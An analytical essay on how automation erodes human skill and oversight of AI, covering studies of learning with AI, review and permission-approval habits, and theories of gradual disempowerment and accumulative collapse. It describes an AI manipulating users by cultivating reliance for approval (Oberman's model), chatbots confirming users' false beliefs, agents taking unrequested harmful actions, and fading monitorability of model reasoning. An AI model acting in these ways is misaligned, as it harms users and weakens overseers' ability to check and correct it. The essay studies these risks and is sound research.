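A lack of skill can be fatal when automation stops. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. French investigators found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. That gap came more from the airline's training than from skills fading through disuse.

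### Learners who never acquire the skill

Experiments on learning give clearer results because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. The tutoring version avoided this harm but produced no clear benefit in the exam.

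Adults who already work in a field can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, 52 programmers worked on two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the total, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

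The programmers with AI also weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
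| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. But the table suggests that people can use AI heavily and still learn if they try to understand its answers. The two people with the best scores had let it write their code.

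Other studies also link reliance on AI to worse performance or slower learning. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, stronger signs in their practice records that AI was doing the work were associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that contests that ban AI may select people who have learned to practice well with it.

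AI may even help beginners in some trades. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software later did better on their own than conventionally trained doctors. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The software showed trainees where to look, but they had to do the rest of the examination themselves.

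The experiments don't show whether people who learn less with AI catch up later. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the two tasks, which took at most 35 minutes. A programmer who failed it could have studied Trio the following week, but programmers who don't realize they learned too little are less likely to do so. Unaided practice may also be hard to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

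A programmer who understands the code and one who doesn't can submit identical work, so employers may not notice the difference for years. Statistics on AI use don't show it either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that these statistics cover how people use the skills they already have, while controlled studies measure learning but only on a small scale. It therefore argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding learning across society.

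### Fewer beginners

A profession also needs jobs in which beginners can learn. In the United States, young people's employment has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

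Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the data show no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than work with it. We would expect this pattern if AI is replacing the routine work that beginners used to learn from.

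Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is premature to blame AI for the fall in the share of beginners among new hires. Jobs that AI can do also tend to be jobs that people can do from home, and a company may be reluctant to hire a beginner who won't have colleagues sitting nearby. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, the fall followed remote work more closely than AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the fall began in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations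 exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

But remote work explains little of the gap in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a regression comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The gap for the youngest workers was 19.3% before adjustments and 18.5% after adjusting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the gap much more, to 5.9%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in these data. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates' job prospects. Or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have settled this, and they note that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in their sample.

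In September 2026, Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This is weak evidence about the supply of skill, because a law graduate who takes a job in a restaurant counts as employed but isn't learning to be a lawyer.

Whether a skill survives depends more on the size and duration of the shortage of beginners than on whether AI or remote work caused it. Suppose a profession in which people work for 40 years starts taking on 19% fewer beginners every year. After ten years it is only about 5% smaller, and after 40 years it settles at 19% below its old size. It would still have plenty of teachers, so this shortage would not end the skill. For the skill to die out, hiring would have to keep falling, or the remaining beginners would have to learn much less than their predecessors did. Because the decline starts slowly, a profession heading for real trouble would look almost normal for its first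 decade.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People have lost many skills to machines without regretting it. Most adults are worse at long division than their grandparents were, but they are no worse off because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. When a calculator breaks, the screen usually goes blank, so anyone can tell. The most common remaining danger is a typing mistake, and rough estimation can catch the worst of those. Making everyone practice long division in case calculators fail would be a waste of time.

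Some AI tools may also help enough to outweigh the loss of skill. In an analysis of 20 randomized trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, detection software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. That is more than the six-point drop in the Polish doctors' unassisted detection rate, so patients might do better with a less practiced doctor using the software than with a more practiced one working alone. Budzyń and colleagues caution that the trials would overstate the benefit if using AI on some days had already made the doctors worse on days without it.

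The comparison with calculators fails if a tool can go wrong in ways that only a skilled person would notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled radiologist alone finds 80 of every 100 tumors, that her software finds 95, and that they miss tumors independently of each other. Together they find 99. If she gets out of practice and could find only 40 alone, they still find 97 together, far more than the 80 she found before she had the software. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and without any warning the software finds only 50 of every 100 tumors on its scans. The software and a skilled radiologist would still find 90 together, but if she is out of practice they would find 70, fewer than she used to find alone. A radiologist who had never learned to read scans alone would catch hardly any of the tumors the software missed, so the hospital might not suspect a problem until patients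 returned with advanced cancer.

So the value of the human skill depends on how often the software fails and how easy its failures are to notice. Better software fails less often, which strengthens the argument for letting the skill go. A hospital could also run a second program as a check, which would help if the two programs fail on different scans. But both might fail on images from a new scanner if neither was trained on such images, and someone would still have to decide which program was right when they disagreed. As Bainbridge pointed out about reliable systems, the rarer the failures, the less practice people get in recognizing them. Losing the skill to supervise AI is therefore more serious than losing a skill that AI has made unnecessary.

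### Retraining and reserves

The speed of relearning determined the outcome in Lambiotte's model, but there is little direct evidence on how long relearning takes after years of relying on AI. The closest evidence is the Norwegian trial, in which experienced doctors did about as well after giving up the software as before using it, but they had used it only for months. People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but that doesn't help someone who never had it. An American radiologist normally trains for about nine years after college, including medical school, so a hospital that discovered a shortage today could not fill it with people starting medical school now until the mid-2030s.

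Maintaining a skill takes less time than rebuilding it, but it requires frequent practice. In a trial published by Anderson and colleagues in 2019, hospital staff practiced cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) on a mannequin at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who had practiced every month performed excellent CPR, compared with 15% of those who had practiced once a year. Regulations that require only an annual refresher might therefore not preserve much skill.

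To keep up their skills, American airline pilots must by law have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. In 2013 the regulator also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The landing requirement works because regulators can count landings and ground a pilot who has made too few. It would be harder to measure a lawyer's ability to reason through a case without a chatbot.

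In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy dropped its full course in navigating by the stars, since satellite positioning was easier and far more accurate. It reintroduced lessons in 2015, amid worries that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. By then many younger Navy officers had never learned the method, but merchant navy officers had kept learning it, so teachers and textbooks were easy to find.

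Doctors' skill in vaginal breech birth has recovered less fully. A large trial in 2000 found that breech babies, who are positioned feet or bottom first, did better if doctors planned a cesarean section. Hospitals in many countries stopped planning vaginal breech births, and new doctors got few chances to learn how to manage them. Professional bodies in the US and Canada later accepted planned vaginal birth again for some women, but only with an experienced doctor, and by then fewer doctors had that experience. No machine caused this loss, but reasonable decisions by individual hospitals disrupted the training of new doctors within a few years.

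People have also rebuilt a skill after nearly everyone who had it was gone. In the 2000s the US government needed more Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish old nuclear warheads. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the agency responsible had kept few records of how to make it, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. Recovering the process cost $69 million and contributed to a delay of at least a year. Engineers eventually discovered that the material had depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that their newer process removed this impurity. The original workers hadn't known that it mattered, so even perfect notes would have left it out.

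The engineers had samples of the old material and a government willing to pay. Most professions would lack a comparable budget and a single product to test their work against. They would depend on another country or institution that had kept the skill, as the Navy could depend on merchant officers. If hospitals everywhere adopted the same kind of software at about the same time, there might be nowhere left to relearn how to read scans without it, unless some hospitals kept training people to do so.

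## How is human oversight lost one step at a time?

A hospital whose staff can read scans unaided has people who can tell when its software is wrong. *Human oversight* of AI depends on such people, but it takes more than skill. It consists of four practical abilities: understanding what an AI system does, checking its results, stopping it, and reversing what it has done. A radiologist who spots a bad reading but can't hold back the report can check the system but not stop it.

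*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Understanding and checking roughly correspond to sensing, while stopping and reversing are ways of intervening. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, an editor who no longer corrects every comma may still decide what the newspaper prints.

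### How a careful office loses each ability

Suppose a city's housing office starts using AI to decide 10,000 benefit claims a month, and it gets ten of them seriously wrong. At first, caseworkers read every file and click to approve each decision before the letter goes out. After a few months of mostly correct decisions, they start clicking without reading, so they rarely stop a wrong letter even though they still could.

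The manager notices and asks them to read one file in ten properly instead. This is sensible, because a sample is enough to reveal a common fault. If the software mishandled 2% of claims, a sample of 1,000 files would contain about 20 examples. But if a fault affected only 20 families a month, a one-in-ten sample would miss all 20 in 12% of months, and a one-in-a-hundred sample would miss them all in 82% of months. The caseworkers also see fewer of the odd cases that taught them how the software behaves, so they understand it less well.

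Next, the office buys a second AI system to check the first. The second system reads every file, which the staff had stopped doing. But both systems may fail on the same cases, and the staff would miss those cases too because they see only the files that the second system flags.

Finally, the office scraps its procedure for deciding claims by hand and doesn't replace the caseworkers who retire. It can still reverse any single decision but can no longer go back to working without AI. The US Coast Guard took a similar step in 2010, when it switched off Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio beacons for navigation. Satellite navigation was more accurate, and closing the network saved money. Eight years later, Congress passed a law calling for a new ground-based backup for satellite timing signals.

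Changes in the AI itself can also leave people understanding less of what it does. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this opportunity was fragile because changes in training could remove it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

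### Why an uneventful record is weak evidence

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations despite contrary evidence, and to overlook problems it doesn't flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. Because experience reduces the bias, a profession that loses its experts becomes more prone to it.

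Automation bias affects single decisions, but an organization's standards can also slip over years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. The designers had expected no damage to these rings, but one came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage and decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, so the shuttle kept flying. Each safe return made that amount of damage seem normal, and the engineers judged the next case against it.

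Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which each uneventful exception becomes the new standard. In her account, managers followed procedures that allowed every step, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Normalization resembles a shifting baseline, except that people examine each change and find a reason to accept it.

The housing office could lose oversight the same way even more easily, because checking less makes the record look better. Caseworkers who read every file find about ten serious errors a month. If they read one file in ten, they find about one error a month, and if they read one in a hundred, they find about one a year. A manager who forgets to adjust for the sample size will conclude that the software has improved and may cut the sample again. Because the office relies on these checks to learn that it needs more of them, the decline in oversight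 reinforces itself, which is what makes accumulation dangerous.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements of this kind of pressure come from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analyzed 196,212 of these requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

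The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI's share of this increase is less certain. A study by He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but some other methods gave much smaller effects. Whatever the cause, the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

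| Pull requests that received | Share at first | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the first column describes early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, so people at this company checked more than before but still fell further behind. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

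So far, the shift has done no visible damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. Reversals may be rare because the code is good, or because fewer people look at it closely enough to find its problems.

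Reviewers were also still checking AI-written code. It drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Late in the study, though, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Its official target counted merged pull requests, so a manager who watched only that number would have seen the gain in speed but not the change in who reviewed the code.

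The company had placed no limits on spending for AI tools, and most companies will probably change more slowly. Its figures show one way that oversight can weaken, but they don't show a threshold past which it can't be restored. The company could presumably restore human review by hiring more reviewers or slowing down, provided that enough of its developers still understood the code.

### Saying yes out of habit

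AI agents that act on a person's computer often ask for permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. A careful reader would also approve 97% if that many were safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users failed to read the requests. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were not agreeing to everything.

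An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. The decline is consistent with approval becoming a habit, but boredom and fatigue could also cause it.

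Users also make their exceptions permanent. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered almost any command. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. If nothing goes wrong after a user grants an exception, the user has no particular reason to withdraw it.

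Experienced users may be shifting from approving each of an agent's actions to watching it and stepping in when needed. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. Watching for problems may be a better use of attention than approving every step, as long as the person watching can see them.

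### Code, research and a promise at Anthropic

AI companies delegate much of their own work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) adds that human code review had become the constraint on the company's work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though still under human supervision.

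Anthropic reports all these figures about itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. Surveying staff instead might not be much more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. METR, which measures AI capabilities, found in its own 2025 trial that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

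The figures are good evidence that delegation is increasing, but not that oversight is shrinking at the same rate. A research director also delegates most of the work and can still oversee it. To measure the loss, Anthropic would have to report what share of Claude-led work at least one employee understood well enough to find a serious mistake in it.

Companies can also change their promises to pause development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least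 careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one company, but every company in a close race could make it, and then none of them would pause. Similarly, none of Kahn's railway passengers could save the train alone. The Next Web reports that by June Anthropic was calling for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, which would address this problem.

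Dropping the pledge did not remove anyone's ability to stop, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later that year after incidents involving their agents. The change also differs from the normalization Vaughan described, because Anthropic made it openly and gave reasons that outsiders could dispute. But the company now has a weaker commitment to stop while it is delegating more of the work it might need to stop.

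### Advice that nobody else checks

When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner, usually only that person reviews the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this kind of oversight works, using 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. For example, they rated the potential for distorted action as mild when a user asked whether to send a text message right away, and as severe when a user handed over many decisions in several areas of life.

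To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be more than one level off only for the severe cases.

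Even the most common form of severe potential, the potential to distort users' beliefs about reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the AI had enthusiastically confirmed something the user already suspected, such as a plot by relatives or the police, rather than inventing it. In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable. If people held 100 million AI conversations a day, a figure that Sharma and colleagues consider conservative, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

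The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. Users rarely pushed back, and they often asked the AI to write personal messages that they then sent unchanged.

Actual harm was harder to detect. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that the user had acted against their own values. Some people sent a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it. Most users who adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they would have had no reason to report harm. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret something later may never return to the chat to say so.

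The team analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't explain the whole increase. The data don't show that AI use was making people more dependent, though, because the increase could have other causes. As models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have rated fewer technical answers, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

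People gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. This could be a problem if companies train their models on such ratings. Many companies use a *preference model*, software that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, and had it pick the best of up to 32 candidate answers. Picking from more candidates did not clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering answers, so training with this preference model would probably leave the problem about where it was.

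### Why checking each answer is not enough

Sharma and colleagues studied one conversation at a time, so they could not see reliance build up over months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models that process mathematically for an AI that can only give advice. Such an AI seems safe because the user can ignore any answer, and a developer could check before launch that no single answer can do much harm.

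In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice in a share ε of cases and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. This share changes from one round to the next:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, for instance through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round the AI either just answers, with η at zero, or *cultivates* reliance. Its reward is the user's approval. A cultivating message is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by c in that round. But people who rely on the AI second-guess it less, so every unit of reliance raises approval by α in each later round. The AI maximizes its total approval, counting approval one round later only γ times as much.

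Oberman's example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, with no fading. The first cultivating message lowers the AI's reward by 0.1, then raises it by 0.01 in every later round. After discounting, these later gains total 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so cultivating increases the AI's total reward only in the longer one. The AI's best policy therefore depends on the session's length, even though the system and its goals are the same.

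In this example, the person would always choose a difficult task he values if left alone, and the AI steers him toward an easier one. If the relationship has no set end, the AI's best policy is to cultivate his reliance for 64 rounds and then stop, because there is little more to gain. By then he follows the advice about 47% of the time, so he can count on only 53% of the value he could have secured by himself. With γ at 0.99, the AI continues cultivating until he follows the advice about 90% of the time.

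A safety check on single answers cannot detect a gradual increase in reliance. The check that Oberman analyzes requires that no message shift the person's behavior by more than his current level of reliance. Every message passes, because advice can only affect the cases in which he follows it. A message that cultivates reliance may even recommend what he was already going to do, which changes nothing that day but makes him more likely to follow the next piece of advice. Even if a developer certifies at launch that reliance is zero, the conversation will change that level.

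Oberman finds that two other safeguards work better. One is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't loosen, which limits how much control the person can lose from then on. But his general guarantee is weak for long relationships. With γ at 0.95, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%. The other safeguard is to erase the AI's influence at regular intervals, for instance by wiping its memory. In the example, resetting after every 15 rounds would remove the incentive to cultivate. Both safeguards would also sacrifice some useful help, and neither would undo what the person had already done on the AI's advice or restore skills lost through disuse.

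Oberman proves what would happen if the model's assumptions held, but nobody has measured its most important quantity, α, the extra approval that comes from reliance. The high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data hint that α might be positive, but their test of a preference model suggests that the incentive may be weak in practice. Oberman also assumes that people either follow advice or ignore it, whereas a thoughtful user might combine it with her own knowledge and make a better plan than she would by doing either. Reliance has no point of no return in the model, since a reset can bring it back down. But a decision already made on bad advice, such as selling a house, may be impossible to reverse.

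### When delegation improves control

People who approve almost everything exercise little control, so replacing them with a good automated check might increase control. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to an automated check. The check blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped six that the check had allowed.

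People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. The other 110 got past both. Adding a human approver to the automated check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people helped least with the commands that the software missed.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it made the automated check the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes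 changes to live systems.

This is a good argument for automating routine approvals. If the agent blocks the worst commands itself and asks only about a few doubtful ones, users may think more carefully about those. In Chin and colleagues' terms, users give up control over individual commands and may gain control over the result.

Whether they do gain it depends partly on what they focus on. Since people rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, an hour reviewing plans probably achieves more than an hour reviewing commands. Oversight moves to a higher level if the agent's users spend the time they save reading more plans. If they use that time to run more agents instead, there may be nobody checking either the plans or the commands.

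People who don't depend on the automated check also need to test it. Anthropic knows that its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands only because it planted some and counted how many they caught. The housing office could plant wrong decisions among its claims every month and count how many reach the letter stage. If the office has improved its control, fewer will get through than when caseworkers read every file, even when the errors are of a kind that neither AI system has met before. If it has lost control, more will get through, or nobody will be running the test.

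The office needs a separate test of whether it can stop using the systems and go back to working without them, because when an automated check works well, people may not notice that they can no longer manage without it. Once a month, the office could turn both systems off and decide a day's claims by hand. If that takes longer every year, or the staff make more mistakes, the office is becoming less able to go back, even if its software performs well on the other days.

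## Can separate losses combine into an unrecoverable collapse?

A housing office that can no longer decide claims by hand might borrow caseworkers from a neighboring city, but not if that city bought the same software and let its own caseworkers go. A loss that one office or profession could repair may become permanent if others lose the same ability at the same time, or lose something the repair depends on.

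There are two arguments that separate harms from AI could combine into an unrecoverable loss for whole societies. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in a sudden collapse, while gradual disempowerment leaves people unable to steer a society that may otherwise work well. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the two as a single class of risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes both, calls them both gradual disempowerment.

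Grouping Kasirzadeh's argument with gradual disempowerment hides a conflict between them. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on AI leaving society fragile, while gradual disempowerment depends on AI being so competent that institutions stop needing people. Each could be true of a different country or decade, but evidence for one may count against the other.

### Many disruptions and a trigger

Kasirzadeh's argument has five steps:

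1. Many different AI systems each cause some local disruption.
2. Each disruption spreads along particular connections, because an AI system usually affects one cluster of institutions rather than all of them.
3. Disruptions from different clusters meet and amplify one another.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so a new disruption is more likely to worsen the existing instability.
5. A trigger causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

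Her diagram shows the decline as a zigzag, with local recoveries. Her argument depends mostly on the claim that self-correction weakens, since otherwise the damage could level off. She doesn't measure that weakening, and says that researchers still need to model the changing feedback and check their models against history and experiments.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next. Criminals break into networked refrigerators and mirrors, first to steal identities and later to build botnets, large groups of hijacked devices that can attack power grids.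 Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

Governments of all kinds watch nearly everyone, so people censor themselves. Privacy has largely disappeared, and discriminatory profiling is common. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 without creating enough new ones, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centered one, each with its own technology and finance.

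Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose power. Financial markets, already destabilized by AI, collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

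### Can the trigger be that large?

Kasirzadeh says in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile system, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is not modest. Someone who holds the decisive view could accept the entire story and say that the attack was the catastrophe and the previous fifteen years were background.

One defense is that the attack itself resulted from accumulation. The botnets grew gradually, and Kasirzadeh describes the attack as the culmination of escalating threats. But this defense makes the other harms less important. If the attack depended mainly on insecure refrigerators, manufacturers could have prevented it by securing them, even if nobody restored trust, jobs or privacy.

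A better defense is that a healthy society would have survived the same attack. The hypothesis depends on this claim, but the scenario never compares a healthy society with a weakened one. Real blackouts give only a rough idea of what a healthy society can survive. In July 2012, a grid failure hit a region of India with about 600 million people. Operators restored most of the supply within a day, and Indian society did not collapse. An attack that destroyed equipment could cause a far longer outage, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. If an outage that long on three continents would ruin any society, the accumulated harms hardly affect the outcome.

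A smaller trigger would make the hypothesis easier to test. Suppose an ordinary accident cuts power across one country. The restart software doesn't work in these conditions, and the engineers, who have always relied on it, have never restarted the grid by hand. The government publishes footage of the failed equipment, but half the country thinks it is fake and blames a foreign attack. Officials can't tell which automated systems are making the outage worse, so they are afraid to switch any off. As a result, the outage lasts three weeks instead of a day.

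In this smaller version, accumulated losses turn a survivable accident into a disaster. Investigators could check each part, for example by timing a manual restart or asking whether people would believe the footage. The claim that no single large event is needed may still be right, but the 2040 scenario doesn't support it. The smaller version supports it better, though it ends in three terrible weeks rather than a permanent collapse.

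### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast their argument with stories of an abrupt AI takeover. The original paper made six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
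3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence over one makes the others worse. Companies can use economic power to shape regulation, for instance, and then use the regulation to gain more economic power.
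6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

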